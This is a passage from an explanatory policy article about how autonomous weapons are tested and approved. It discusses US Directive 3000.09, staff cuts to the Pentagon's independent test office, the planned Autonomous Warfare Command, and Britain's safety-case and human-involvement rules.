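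It could also install the system now but keep the automatic mode locked until war begins. This would remove most of the danger in peacetime and keep most of the benefit in war, if the ship had some warning and the crew had practised. There are often more options between using a weapon and withholding it than either side in the debate suggests.

Finally, putting cars into use early helps partly because developers can find and correct mistakes. In the truck example, early use was best only because the army could recognise a bad truck within a month. This benefit would be much smaller for weapons whose errors go unnoticed. The argument for early use is therefore stronger for a weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea, where crews can usually tell what they hit, than for one that picks out people in a city.

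While a military tests a weapon, an opponent may get ahead. This argument for speed has no equivalent in cars, and it could justify accepting more risk, especially if the opponent's advantage would last. But if each side cuts testing to keep up, both may end up with less reliable weapons without either gaining a lead.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on approving autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a person has to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, but doesn't have to approve each target.

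The directive requires realistic testing during development and in operational conditions. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from its operator. Testers must check it again after significant changes, including those from machine learning.

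Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that protect ships and bases from sudden attack, are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

These requirements are sensible, but the directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence". Two reviewers could look at the same 3,000 successful trials and reach opposite decisions while both following the rules. With an assurance case, they would at least have to state which doubt they disagreed about.

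The Pentagon doesn't appear to have revised the directive in 2026. In April, the Congressional Research Service described the 2023 version as the latest, and Tan was still calling for updated definitions in July. By law, the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons. The secretary must also give them a report every year until 2029 listing the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

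The directive's own requirements are easier to set aside because they are policy, not law. Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention the directive, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. His new board can waive requirements that aren't in law, which could in principle include the directive's rules on testing. Congress could prevent this by writing those rules into law.

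### The test office and the new command

Someone other than the developer should judge the evidence. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to assess major weapons independently and report to the secretary of defense and Congress. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

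Some of that work may well have been duplicated. But autonomous systems need more testing than the weapons they replace, and the testing has to continue as their software is updated. If the office has as many programmes to assess as before, it now has about half as many staff for each one. The people most likely to fill the gap work for the services and companies that want the weapons approved.

The same pressures will affect the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026. Its job is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and help build and supply unmanned systems quickly. According to Vincent, the team setting it up plans to send the president its pick for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational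 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own part of the command.

A new combatant command needs Congress's approval. According to the memo that set the deadlines, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The team also wants some of a military service's powers, including authority over buying equipment. The milestones Vincent reports cover the commander, careers in robotics, and powers from Congress, but not testing.

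A single command could improve the evidence by collecting reports of failures from every service. An Air Force team might then learn from the drone boat failures off California before making a similar mistake. But if that command also buys and uses the drones and has to meet a deadline, someone outside it will need to say when a drone isn't ready.

### British rules

Britain relies more on written arguments. Its defence safety standard requires a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, published in November 2024, cover a system from planning to retirement and make senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI.

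Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates with British regulations in mind, including some defence requirements. One template deals entirely with changes after deployment. It covers whether each change is a good idea, whether engineers have made it correctly, and whether the organisation can handle further changes. The template would be useful to a department that wants each new model in use within 30 days.

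The two countries' policies are closer on human control. Britain rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", while the American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase specifies how many successful trials a weapon needs. A British official should have a written list of the remaining doubts, but officials in both countries still have to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of people who may never hear about the decision.
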